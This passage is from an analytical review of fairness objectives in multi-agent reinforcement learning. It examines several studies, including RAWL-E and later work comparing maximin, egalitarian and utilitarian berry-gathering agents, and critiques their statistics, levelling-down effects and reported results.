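Sharing a server equally wastes little if all agents can use it equally well, but equality is harder to reach when agents differ. FEN wasted more than alpha-fair SOTO when only two of ten agents could collect one type of resource. The worst-case price of fairness also rises as agents become more unequal.

### Three pursuers and one evader

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, report that fairness barely lowers the total welfare of a skilled team but greatly lowers that of an unskilled one. In their game, three pursuers chase an evader that always moves at speed 1.0. The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one. During training, the pursuers slow down from speed 1.2 to 0.4. Above 1.0, a pursuer can catch the evader alone, but at lower speeds the three have to work together.

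Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did badly once they lost their speed advantage, while pursuers that shared every reward kept making captures down to speed 0.5. They did this by specialising, with two herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. All three learned from the same shared reward, so they were unequal only in how many captures each made. That inequality matters if captures represent something an agent keeps, such as pay.

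Grupen and colleagues define team fairness as zero mutual information between the rewards and the agents' identities, so knowing who an agent is doesn't help predict how often it makes the capture. In practice, they measure how far the entropy of the captures falls below that of an even split. With three pursuers, the score is 0 bits if each makes a third of the captures, 0.66 if they split them 80/10/10, and 1.58 if one makes them all.

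They tested two remedies:

- Fair-E is a hard constraint. All pursuers use the same network parameters, so if two of them swapped places, they would also swap actions. Mathematicians call such a joint policy equivariant. Grupen and colleagues prove that it gives exact team fairness if the pursuers are identical and no pursuer is favoured by its starting position.
- Fair-ER is a soft constraint. Each pursuer keeps its own network but pays a penalty of $\lambda\,(1-\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j))$, averaged over its teammates, where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the headings that two networks choose in the same state. The penalty is zero for equal headings and $2\lambda$ for opposite ones.

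Under Fair-E, the capture rate (the share of episodes that ended in a capture) fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9. Fair-ER reduced it little or not at all down to a speed of 0.8. Below that, the capture rate dropped quickly for large values of $\lambda$, while values between 0.1 and 0.5 kept it from falling until about 0.7 but gave slightly less fairness. At $\lambda=0.9$ the pursuers did no better than under Fair-E, and at $\lambda=1$ they did worse. Grupen and colleagues show the size of these losses only as curves, averaged over 100 test episodes for each of five seeds, and report no significance tests.

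They attribute the loss under Fair-E to pursuers being unable to take different roles, but their definition of equivariance allows this. A shared rule could assign roles by position, for example by having the nearest pursuer make the capture while the others herd. Such a team would be coordinated and, over many episodes, fair. The steep drop therefore reflects what these networks learned, and a better-trained team might lose less.

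The fairness score is also hard to interpret at low speeds. At speeds below 0.9, even the unconstrained pursuers scored well on fairness. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to failure, since agents that catch nothing have equal results. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that these pursuers kept making captures at speeds down to 0.5.

"Skill" in this experiment means the speed of the whole team, and the three pursuers are always equally fast. The results therefore show that fairness lowers total welfare more when the task is harder. The experiment doesn't test agents of unequal ability, and the proof of fairness doesn't apply to them.

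### Ten apples and four

Suppose a tall agent can gather 10 apples and a short one can gather 4, and neither can give apples to the other. If each gathers what it can, the total is 14 and the Gini index is 0.21. The only way to make them equal is for the tall agent to stop at 4, which philosophers call levelling down. The index then falls to 0 and the total to 8, a loss of 43%, while the short agent still has 4 apples.

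Some fairness terms reward levelling down and others don't. If two agents had utilities of 10 and 4, and the first agent's fell to 4, FEN's reward would triple for both agents. Nash welfare would fall from 40 to 16, and any generalized Gini function would fall too, because both drop whenever somebody loses and nobody gains. Maximin would not change, because the minimum is 4 either way.

The effect of inequity aversion depends on its weights. For each apple the tall agent leaves hanging, it loses a reward of 1 and avoids a penalty of $\beta$, so it stops early only if $\beta$ is above 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such weights for people, but a penalty that recurs at every time step can easily add up to more than 1. If the short agent can spoil the tall one's harvest without losing any reward itself, aversion to being behind is harmful at any positive weight, because every spoiled apple reduces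 the short agent's penalty.

One remedy is to compare what each agent gathers with the most it could gather. The tall agent, with 10 out of 10, and the short one, with 4 out of 4, are then both at 100%, so there is no penalty and no reason to gather less.

Suppose the tall agent can help the short one, who gains $k$ apples for each apple the tall agent gives up. Each apple given up narrows the gap by $1+k$, so helping benefits the tall agent when $\beta(1+k)>1$.

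| Short agent's gain per apple given up ($k$) | Helping pays if $\beta$ is above | Equal outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help possible) | 1 | (4, 4) | 8 |
| 0.5 (half gets lost on the way) | 0.67 | (6, 6) | 12 |
| 1 (apples change hands) | 0.5 | (7, 7) | 14 |
| 2 (a boost up to a full branch) | 0.33 | (8, 8) | 16 |

Closing a gap of $D$ apples changes the total by $D(k-1)/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of apples the poorer agent gains for each apple the richer one gives up. If the richer agent has no way to help ($k = 0$), the loss equals the whole gap, so it grows with the difference between the agents. If help creates more than it uses up ($k > 1$), the total rises, and a larger gap means a larger gain.

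The rule that compares agents with their potential does worse in this second world. It does not penalize (10, 4), although handing over three apples would raise the short agent from 4 to 7 and leave the total at 14. A generalized Gini function handles both cases correctly, favouring (10, 4) when no help is possible and (7, 7) when apples can change hands.

### Comparing each agent with its own range

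In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir and colleagues apply the idea of potential to inequity aversion. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays the other, who stays silent, the betrayer serves 5 years and the victim 3. Because the victim serves less time, a penalty on differences would punish the victim for being ahead. If each prisoner's outcome is instead scaled from 0 for their own worst to 1 for their own best, the betrayer scores 1 and the victim 0, which correctly shows who exploited whom.

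For games that unfold over time, they rescale the fading total of past rewards, $e_i$, that the original method compares between agents. If $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that agent $i$'s total has had so far, the agent's position in its own range is

$$p_i=\frac{e_i-l_i}{h_i-l_i}.$$

The penalties for being behind and ahead then use $p$ instead of $e$, and the agent's own reward is unchanged. A second change multiplies both penalty weights by a factor $\phi_i$, which the designer sets higher for agents whose actions affect others more.

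The third change removes the need for each agent to observe all the others. An agent sees only an 11 × 11 window and reads the current $p$ of any agent inside it. For an agent outside the window, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

The rescaling uses the most an agent has achieved, which may be far below what it could achieve. An agent that others have always kept away from the trees has a low maximum, so it can appear to be doing well even with few apples. Levelling down also remains possible. If frost leaves the short agent with 2 of its usual 4 apples, it is at 50% while the tall agent is at 100%, and the penalty returns.

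Demir and colleagues tested the method in two games, with ten training runs per method. In Harvest, five of the ten agents received a reward of 1.5 per apple and the other five received 0.5. Agents could also zap one another, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps.

Selfish agents depleted the orchard. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents. Eating an apple would have narrowed the gap, so the formula alone doesn't explain this. A more likely cause is that the penalty depended mostly on the other agents' harvests, which made it hard for an agent to learn the effect of its own actions. In the version where all ten agents earned the same, inequity aversion had outperformed selfish learning.

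A related method, social value orientation, compares an agent's running reward total, in which older rewards count less, with the others' average. It penalises the agent when the ratio between the two departs from a target, here equality. Under this penalty, low-reward agents mainly zapped high-reward ones, forcibly levelling down their rewards. With the three changes, both groups harvested, the targeted zapping disappeared, and apples lasted longer. Demir and colleagues also report higher returns.

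The sum of rewards is a poor measure of success in this game, however, because an apple is worth three times as much to a high-reward agent as to a low-reward one. If the orchard yields 900 apples, the total is 900 when the two groups share them equally and 1,350 when the low-reward agents get none. Bringing those agents back into the orchard can therefore lower the total even if it saves some trees. Demir and colleagues plot returns separately for each group and don't report an inequality index, so the size of any loss is unclear.

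Coins, their other game, has two agents, each with its own colour of coin. Taking the other agent's coin earns a reward but lowers that agent's return. When one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, selfish agents took every coin they could and ended with average returns of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, and with the three changes both agents learned to take only their own coins.

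The total reward here depends mainly on whether the low-reward agent leaves the other's coins alone. If it takes one, it gains 0.5 and the other loses 3, so the pair loses 2.5. If the high-reward agent takes the other's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1. The pair then gains 0.5, the same as if the low-reward agent had taken its own coin, so the high-reward agent's restraint affects only who gets the reward.

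The corrected method also did better when the same action had different effects for different agents. In a version of Harvest where half the agents had a wider zapping beam, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns above those of selfish agents but widened the gap between the two groups. The corrected method closed the gap and reduced the zapping. Demir and colleagues always tested the three changes together, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the rescaling, the hand-set weights or the local estimates.

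### Payments between unequal agents

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studied unequal agents in a setting where reward can be transferred. Two agents collect coins, and each agent has a hidden skill factor that scales the value of the coins it collects. A third learner, the principal, keeps part of the proceeds. At each step it offers both agents the same share, and an agent that finds the offer too low can refuse to work.

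The share affects the total only by changing how much effort the agents make, because whatever the agents don't get goes to the principal. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Principal's aim | Total | Worst-off party | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 18.0 | 0.05 |
| Its own income | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| None (agents always keep two thirds) | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.05 |
| Own income plus a bonus for the agents' output | 43.0 | 6.9 | 0.15 |
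| Own income minus a penalty on unequal wealth | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.01 |

The first row divides the proceeds between two parties and the others between three, so its minimum can't be compared with theirs. Compared with the fixed share, the penalty on unequal wealth raised the worst-off party from 11.2 to 14.7 and left the total unchanged. This result is close to the one in the apple table's row where apples change hands.

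Results were less stable in a second game, in which agents gather materials, trade and build houses. With a weak penalty the total was 306, compared with 181 under the fixed share, but the results varied a lot between seeds. With the two stronger penalties the total was 152 and 174.

Levelling down can happen even in this setting. Tłuczek and colleagues prove that a principal whose only objective is equal wealth does at least as well by offering contracts that every agent refuses as by offering any others, since all parties then have nothing. They avoid this by keeping the principal's own income in its objective.

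### Equal work for unequal skill

Some designers equalise work instead of reward. In *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025) object that equalising workloads can mean assigning tasks to agents who are bad at them. They penalise a combination of the Gini index of the workloads and the skill lost when tasks don't go to the most skilled agent.

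An expert with skill 1 and a novice with skill 0.5 have four tasks to divide. An equal split has a Gini index of 0 but loses 25% of the available skill. If the expert does all four, no skill is lost but the index is 0.5. The equal split has the lower penalty if the weight on the Gini index is above one third. Below one third, the penalty is lower if the expert does all four.

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, measured what equal work does to a team's success. Three agents of unequal skill have to resuscitate a simulated patient. Jain's index, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/(n\sum_i w_i^2)$, measures how evenly they share the completed tasks $w_i$. It is 1 for an equal split and 1/3 if one of three agents does everything. The method sets a minimum for the index and automatically strengthens the penalty while the team is below it. These are averages over five runs:

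| Required index | Success rate | Index reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.24 |
| 0.85 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.15 |

Without a fairness requirement, one agent apparently did nearly all the work. Sharing some of the work raised the success rate by ten percentage points, probably because it put idle agents to use. Requiring near-equality erased most of that gain, as one would expect if the last tasks to be reassigned went to agents less able to do them. The index is a rough guide to what the teams did. At a requirement of 0.75 it averaged only 0.67, even though Ekpo and colleagues report that the team met the constraint 99% of the time.

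## Agents rewarded for raising the minimum: RAWL-E

AdaFair-MARL's penalty depended on how evenly a team shared its work. A maximin reward depends only on the worst-off agent's outcome, so an agent that is ahead has no reason to hold back unless doing so helps whoever has least. Woodgate and colleagues presented learning agents with such a reward at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. They called the agents RAWL-E, after John Rawls. On average, the RAWL-E agents had a higher total than the baseline agents in both simulated worlds, and their worst-off member did much better. The evidence is stronger for the worst-off agent than for the total, and the paper's significance tests are a poor way to judge either result.

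### Two berry worlds

Four agents live on a grid with 12 berries. On each turn, an agent can move one square, eat a berry from its bag or throw one to another agent. It also picks up any berry on its square that it can harvest. An agent's health falls a little at every step and rises when it eats, and the agent dies if its health reaches zero. An episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if all four agents die.

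The two worlds make the agents unequal in different ways:

- In the capabilities harvest, on an 8 × 4 grid, tall agents can find only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground.
- In the allotment harvest, on a 16 × 4 grid, each agent can pick only in its own plot, and some plots have more berries than others.

Agents can throw berries across the grid in both worlds. Both worlds therefore resemble the mildest form of the example of the tall and the short agent, where one agent gains every apple the other gives up, so equality need not lower the total.

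A new berry grows on a random square whenever an agent eats one, so the total number of berries on the grid and in bags stays at 12. Unlike in Harvest, agents cannot use up the berries, but they can slow regrowth by carrying berries that nobody eats.

Woodgate and colleagues measure two outcomes. One is the number of berries an agent has eaten. The other is its well-being, the number of steps it could still live on its health and the contents of its bag:

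$$\text{well-being}=\frac{\text{health}+0.1\times\text{berries in the bag}}{\text{health lost per step}}$$

Eating a berry adds 0.1 to health and removes 0.1 from the bag, so the agent's well-being doesn't change. Throwing a berry moves that berry's worth of well-being to another agent without changing the total. Total well-being rises only when an agent picks up a berry.

### Harming the worst-off and failing to help

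After each action, a RAWL-E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group, $v_{\min}$, with what it was before. The paper defines the extra reward as

$$F=\begin{cases}+\xi & \text{if } v_{\min}\text{ rose}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } v_{\min}\text{ stayed the same}\\ -\xi & \text{if } v_{\min}\text{ fell}\end{cases}$$

and the agent learns from the environment's reward plus $F$. Woodgate and colleagues call $F$ a self-directed sanction, and liken the positive one to happiness from helping others and the negative one to guilt. In the experiments $\xi$ was 0.4.

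Their description of the experiments gives a different rule, under which an agent receives −0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action, and 0 if it had no such option.

Suppose the four agents have 12, 9, 6 and 3 days left, and the best-off agent carries a berry worth two days. If it throws the berry to the worst-off, the agents have 10, 9, 6 and 5 days left, and the thrower earns 0.4 under either rule. If it walks away, the minimum stays at 3. The formula then gives it 0, but the experimental rule gives it −0.4.

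The two rules also differ for the worst-off agent. Its own health falls on every turn, so under the formula it loses 0.4 whenever it fails to find a berry, even if there was none within reach. The experimental rule makes more sense, because it puts the pressure on agents that can help. The reward table doesn't show which rule the agents learned from. It lists 0 for making no difference to the minimum and −0.4 for not improving it, and an action that leaves the minimum unchanged fits both descriptions.

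Under both rules, the reward is the same however far the minimum moves. Over an episode, the sanctions therefore measure how often an agent helped, not how well off the worst-off agent ended up. The rules also overlook some help when agents are tied for the minimum. If two agents both have 3 days left, throwing a berry to one of them leaves the minimum at 3 and earns no sanction, even though it does some good. A generalized Gini welfare function would register the improvement.

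### The lower berry rewards

RAWL-E agents can earn sanctions that the baseline agents cannot. To keep the comparison fair, Woodgate and colleagues paid them less for berries:

| Event | Baseline | RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Picking up a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trying to eat or throw when it is impossible | −0.2 | −0.1 |
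| Dying | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raising the minimum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Not raising the minimum | 0 | −0.4 |

It is unclear what this adjustment protects against, because the study measures berries and days of life, not reward, so extra reward could not inflate the results directly. The adjustment does change the relative value of the actions. For a baseline agent, a throw is worth half as much as eating, while for a RAWL-E agent it is worth 63% as much before any sanction. The penalty for a failed throw is also half as large for a RAWL-E agent as for a baseline agent, so a RAWL-E agent loses less reward while learning to throw.

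These changes alone probably don't explain the results. An agent with a berry can eat it or throw it to the worst-off agent. For a baseline agent, the immediate reward is 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. With the lower berry rewards and no sanction, eating would still bring more than throwing, 0.8 compared with 0.5. With the sanction, throwing brings more, because its reward rises to 0.9 while eating brings 0.4 under the experimental rule (or 0.8 under the formula). A third group with the lower rewards and no sanction would have settled the question, but Woodgate and colleagues did not train one.

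The agents' behaviour fits this arithmetic. The program records each agent's habits as if-then rules, such as "if my health is high and a neighbour's well-being is low, throw a berry". A rule counts as a norm when 90% of the agents share it, which in a group of four means all of them. In the capabilities harvest, the average number of times agents used throwing norms was 14.6 in the baseline and 26.6 with RAWL-E. In the allotment harvest, it was 26.3 in the baseline and 41.9 with RAWL-E.

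Woodgate and colleagues also report that the throwing norms had higher "fitness" among RAWL-E agents. This is weaker evidence, because they calculate fitness by multiplying how much a norm is used by the reward it brings, and that reward includes the sanction. In the algorithm they describe, the norms are only a record, and a neural network trained on the reward picks every action. The experiment therefore compares two reward schemes.

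### Results in both worlds

The table gives averages from 2,000 test episodes per group. An asterisk marks a difference that Woodgate and colleagues report as significant at p < 0.01 on a Mann-Whitney test, and $d$ is Cohen's measure of effect size.

| Outcome | Capabilities: baseline | RAWL-E | $d$ | Allotment: baseline | RAWL-E | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 0.45 | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64* |
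| Worst-off agent's well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 3.71* | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09* |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.58* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58* |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 0.04 | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Worst-off agent's berries | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Gini index of berries | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63* | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.32* |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 0.18* | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11* |

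RAWL-E did better in every row. Total well-being was 5% higher in the capabilities harvest and 16% higher in the allotment harvest, while the worst-off agent gained 32% and 51%. Total berries eaten rose by only 3% and 9%.

Subtracting the worst-off agent's well-being from the total shows how the other three fared. In the capabilities harvest, they had a combined 29.44 days in the baseline and 29.36 with RAWL-E, so practically the whole gain went to the worst-off agent. In the allotment harvest, the other three also gained, from 44.32 to 48.98.

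A throw only moves well-being between agents, so it doesn't by itself explain the higher totals. Plausibly, they rise because the receiver eats a berry that would otherwise have sat in a bag, and a new one grows for somebody to pick. Agents that stay alive also keep gathering. Woodgate and colleagues don't test these explanations. They attribute the smaller effect in the capabilities harvest to crowding, because its grid is half the size and the agents have to walk around each other to reach berries.

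They write in their summary that social welfare improved, "indicated by higher cumulative resource consumption". Resource consumption means berries eaten, and they found no significant difference in that measure in either world. The significant gain was in total well-being, and only in the allotment harvest. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate's (2025) summary of her doctoral work, repeats without qualification that the RAWL-E groups had higher social welfare.

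### Fifty steps, not 2,000 episodes

Woodgate and colleagues report the difference in survival ($d=0.11$) as significant but the difference in total berries eaten ($d=0.14$) as not significant. They report even a difference with $d=0.27$ as not significant, although with 2,000 independent episodes per group, a $d$ of about 0.08 would be enough for significance at the 1% level. If the outcomes have roughly bell-shaped distributions, no single sample size can make $d=0.11$ significant but $d=0.27$ not significant.

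Two sample sizes can. The next table converts $d$ into an approximate $t$ statistic, which must exceed about 2.6 for significance at the 1% level. The Mann-Whitney test uses ranks, so these values are only a guide to its results.

| Difference | $d$ | Reported as significant | $t$ with 2,000 observations | $t$ with 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total berries, allotment | 0.14 | no | 4.4 | 0.7 |
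| Worst-off agent's berries, allotment | 0.27 | no | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Total well-being, capabilities | 0.45 | no | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| Gini index of berries, capabilities | 0.63 | yes | 19.9 | 3.2 |
| Total well-being, allotment | 0.64 | yes | 20.2 | 3.2 |
| Steps survived, capabilities | 0.18 | yes | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Steps survived, allotment | 0.11 | yes | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The test results for survival are consistent with 2,000 observations, and those for every other outcome with 50. A test that finds $d=0.63$ significant but not $d=0.45$ must have had between about 34 and 65 observations per group, and an episode has 50 steps. Woodgate and colleagues therefore probably used time steps as their sample for every outcome except survival, which has only one value per episode.

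This is an inference from the printed numbers, and anyone could check it against the code that they published. Other details in the paper support it. According to the captions, the plots of total and minimum well-being show values at each step, summed over the episodes and "normalised by step frequency". This presumably means that they averaged each step over all the episodes that lasted that long, which leaves 50 averages per group. They also say that they chose the Mann-Whitney test because the sample was small, which 2,000 episodes are not. (The symbol they use for the sample size is the one for the number of agents, but a comparison of four agents with four others could never reach p < 0.01.)

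The spread in berries eaten also suggests that the reported figures are averages across the steps of an episode. If a count climbs steadily from zero, its standard deviation across the steps is 58% of its mean. The reported standard deviations for total berries and for the worst-off agent's berries are 60% to 67% of the mean in both groups and both worlds. Chance could produce one such spread but is unlikely to produce all eight. If the count does grow steadily, the reported averages are about half the final counts, and the groups in the allotment harvest ended their episodes with roughly 38 and 41 berries eaten.

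### Effect sizes that are too small and too large

If the sample consists of time steps, the tests on berries can detect only large differences. Both groups' counts start at zero and climb, so the values from one group's 50 steps overlap almost completely with the other's, even if one group is ahead at every step. If the counts rise steadily, the RAWL-E agents would have had to eat about 43% more berries than the baseline for the Mann-Whitney test to reach p < 0.01, and the test would have missed any loss smaller than about 30%. The finding of "no significant difference" in berries eaten therefore provides very little evidence about whether the fairness term lowered the total.

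Cohen's $d$ has the same defect here, because its standard deviation mostly reflects how much an agent eats between the start and the end of an episode. The label "negligible" for $d=0.14$ means only that 9% more berries is a small difference compared with how much the count grows over 50 steps.

For well-being, the error inflates the effect size instead. The worst-off agent's well-being stays fairly level during an episode, and averaging each step over up to 2,000 episodes removes almost all the variation between episodes. In the capabilities harvest, the remaining standard deviation is 0.36 days for the baseline and 0.62 for RAWL-E, so a gain of 1.88 days gives a $d$ of 3.71. Because $d$ leaves out most of the variation between episodes, it doesn't show that the worst-off agent did better in nearly every one.

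The p-values for well-being are also too low, because 50 successive time steps may be worth only a handful of independent observations.

A proper analysis by episode might well have made the results look better. Suppose the standard deviation in total berries between episodes was 12, about the largest reported. With 2,000 episodes per group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.38. The gain of 1.66 berries in the allotment harvest would then be more than four standard errors from zero. In the capabilities harvest, the 95% interval for the change would run from a loss of 2% to a gain of 7%, which would rule out a loss of 5%. These particular trained agents probably did not lose much by being fair.

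The paper's figures allow such an interval without extra assumptions only for survival. RAWL-E groups lasted 1.6 to 3.3 steps longer than baseline groups in the capabilities harvest and 0.4 to 1.3 steps longer in the allotment harvest. The gain in the allotment harvest is small partly because the baseline agents already survived for 47 of the 50 possible steps.

### The number of training runs

These calculations concern agents that have already been trained. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the number of training runs, and the reported results don't suggest more than one run for each group in each world.

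If there was only one training run for each kind of agent, the totals are weak evidence about the reward scheme. Suppose that total well-being has a standard deviation of 10% between training runs of the same agents. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 14%, so chance could easily produce a gain of 5%, and a gain of 16% would not be surprising. The worst-off agent's gains of 32% and 51% are harder to attribute to chance, although the minimum may well vary more between runs than the total does.

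Woodgate and colleagues also tried other settings, including two agents instead of four, smaller grids, and 8 or 16 berries, and state that RAWL-E had higher welfare, fairness and survival throughout. If they trained new agents for each setting, these trials informally repeat the experiment, and such consistent results are unlikely to be luck. But they give no figures for these trials, so a reader can't tell how large the differences were.

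They also report results for only one size of sanction, and it was fairly large. An agent that missed a chance to help at every step would lose 20 over an episode, more than the 16 it would earn by picking up and eating ten berries, which is about what a RAWL-E agent seems to have managed in the allotment harvest. A weaker sanction might have raised the minimum almost as much, while a stronger one might have lowered the total, because every throw takes a turn the agent could have spent walking to a berry.

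### Misprints and missing deaths

For the allotment harvest, the table in Woodgate and colleagues' paper gives the baseline's total well-being as 51.50. The text gives it as 20.60, which would mean that RAWL-E nearly tripled it, but 20.60 is the number of berries that RAWL-E agents ate. The table must be right, since only 51.50 is consistent with the reported $d$ of 0.64. The published version still contains the error.

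The effect sizes for the throwing norms are wrong too. In the capabilities harvest, for example, the use of these norms rose by 12.0, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 20.5. Any pooled standard deviation must lie between those two values, so $d$ is between 0.58 and 0.73, but the paper gives 0.25. The other three effect sizes in that table are also outside their possible ranges.

A more serious problem is that the listed health settings conflict with the reported episode lengths. Agents start with a health of 5.0 and lose 0.01 per step, so an agent that never ate would live for 500 steps, and none could die in an episode of 50. Yet the average episode in the capabilities harvest ended after about 40 steps, and an episode ends early only when all four agents are dead. The other values that Woodgate and colleagues list as having tried don't resolve the conflict, because even with the faster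 decay of 0.1 per step, a starving agent would last exactly 50 steps.

The well-being formula also gives impossible results with these settings. Each agent would start with 500 days left, or 2,000 for the group, but the reported totals are between 35 and 60. (As written, the formula gives −500, because the paper enters the health loss as a negative number.) The agents must have started with less health than reported, or lost it faster. The comparison between the groups can still be valid if both had the same rules. But without the true settings, readers can't work out how many days a berry was worth, or whether a gain of 8 days for the group is large.

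The averages probably cover only living agents. If a dead agent counted as having zero days left, the average minimum would fall towards zero during an episode, especially in the capabilities harvest, where whole groups often died, but the reported minimum barely changes. The formulas in a later study, *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025), cover only living agents.

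This would make the minimum a flawed measure, because it rises when the worst-off agent dies. In a group with 12, 9, 6 and 3 days left, losing the last agent raises the minimum from 3 to 6, and a program that applied the sanction rule mechanically might reward the others for that death. The RAWL-E groups survived longer, which suggests that they did not learn to exploit this. If they kept weak agents alive for longer, those agents would have lowered the groups' average minimum, so the benefit to the worst-off may be larger than the figures in the table.

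### The missing comparison group

The baseline agents learned only from their own rewards, so the study compares fairness with a form of self-interest. Those rewards included 0.5 for every throw, which is why Woodgate and colleagues call the agents "cooperative". This is a crude way to encourage help, since the reward is the same whether the receiver is starving or well fed. Under the printed rules, two agents could even collect it repeatedly by throwing the same berries back and forth.

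Compared with this baseline, there is no sign in either world that rewarding agents for raising the minimum lowered total welfare. The worlds are small and unusually favourable to this result, because a berry is worth as much to the receiver as to the thrower and new berries keep growing. If half of every thrown berry were lost, the same sanction would push agents towards transfers that reduce total welfare.

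Woodgate and colleagues did not train any agents to maximise the group's total well-being, so their results can't show how far the RAWL-E agents were from the highest total they could have reached, or how much well-being the group gave up to help the worst-off. Woodgate and Ajmeri later included a group trained on total welfare in a similar berry game.

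## Maximin, equality and total utility compared directly

In their later experiment, Woodgate and Ajmeri compared agents rewarded for raising the minimum utility, for equality, for total utility, or for some combination of these. They trained all the agents in the same game.

### Five societies in one berry game

In Woodgate and Ajmeri's game, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can throw berries to one another across the grid. An episode lasts 200 steps, or ends earlier if all the agents die. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes.

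Egoist agents learn from the environment's reward alone. Three other kinds of agent also receive a bonus or a penalty after each action, depending on how the action changed the well-being of the living agents, $u_i$:

- Utilitarian agents get the bonus if the sum $\sum_i u_i$ rose.
- Maximin agents get it if the lowest value, $\min_i u_i$, rose.
- Egalitarian agents get it if the total distance from the mean, $\sum_i |u_i-\bar u|$, fell.

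A change in the opposite direction brings a penalty, and no change brings neither a reward nor a penalty. The fifth kind, PriENE, receives the average of the three signals.

| Society | Total berries | Change from egoists | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | Gini index | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 69.12 | | 2.06 | 35.48 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | +12% | 1.96 | 42.90 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
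| Maximin | 79.51 | +15% | 2.09 | 37.95 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | −5% | 3.23 | 29.28 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE (combined) | 78.64 | +14% | 2.81 | 35.00 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

A principle's name was a poor guide to which outcome it improved. The maximin agents had the highest total but hardly raised the minimum, while the egalitarian agents raised the minimum most and were the only group to lose some of the total. Subtracting the egoists' figures shows who gained:

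| Society | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | All others together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −0.10 | +7.42 | +0.70 | +8.02 |
| Maximin | +0.03 | +2.47 | +7.89 | +10.39 |
| Egalitarian | +1.17 | −6.20 | +1.73 | −3.30 |
| PriENE (combined) | +0.75 | −0.48 | +9.25 | +9.52 |

Nearly all of the utilitarian gain went to the best-off agent, and most of the maximin gain went to agents in the middle. In the egalitarian society, the other agents gained about half a berry for every berry the best-off agent lost. The egalitarian society had 13.7 fewer berries in total than the maximin society, but its worst-off member had 1.14 more.

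These figures are weak evidence. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary. They report no standard deviations or statistical tests, and don't say how many training runs they did. If they trained each society once and totals vary by 10% between runs, chance could produce any of the four changes in the total. The worst-off agent's 57% gain in the egalitarian society is larger, but it is little more than one berry.

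Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that the combined agents beat the egalitarian ones on equality and the utilitarian ones on the total, but the margins are only 0.01 on the Gini index and 2% of the berries. Woodgate's doctoral summary makes the stronger claim that PriENE societies had higher fairness and sustainability than single-principle ones, but in the table PriENE is best on only two of the five measures, the Gini index and survival.

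### What each signal rewards

Part of the explanation may be that each signal reports only the direction of a change. Suppose four agents have 12, 9, 6 and 3 berries, and that well-being is simply the number of berries. Counting a bonus as +1 and a penalty as −1, the signals respond as follows:

| Event | Result | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest finds a berry | 13, 9, 6, 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
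| The poorest finds a berry | 12, 9, 6, 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The richest gives one to the poorest | 11, 9, 6, 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
| The richest gives one to the second-poorest | 11, 9, 7, 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.33 |
| The second-poorest gives one to the poorest | 12, 9, 5, 4 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| The richest loses a berry | 11, 9, 6, 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The utilitarian signal encourages agents to find berries but not to share them, so it is unsurprising that the agent with the most plentiful colour gained most. The egalitarian signal penalises the richest agent for finding a berry and rewards it for losing one. This is levelling down, and it would explain why the best-off agent in the egalitarian society ended up worse off and the society's total fell.

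Averaging removes this defect. The combined signal still rewards every kind of gift in the table, but it is neutral when the richest agent finds or loses a berry, so the environment's own reward still encourages finding one. This fits the results, in which the combined agents had a higher minimum than the egoists and no loss in total.

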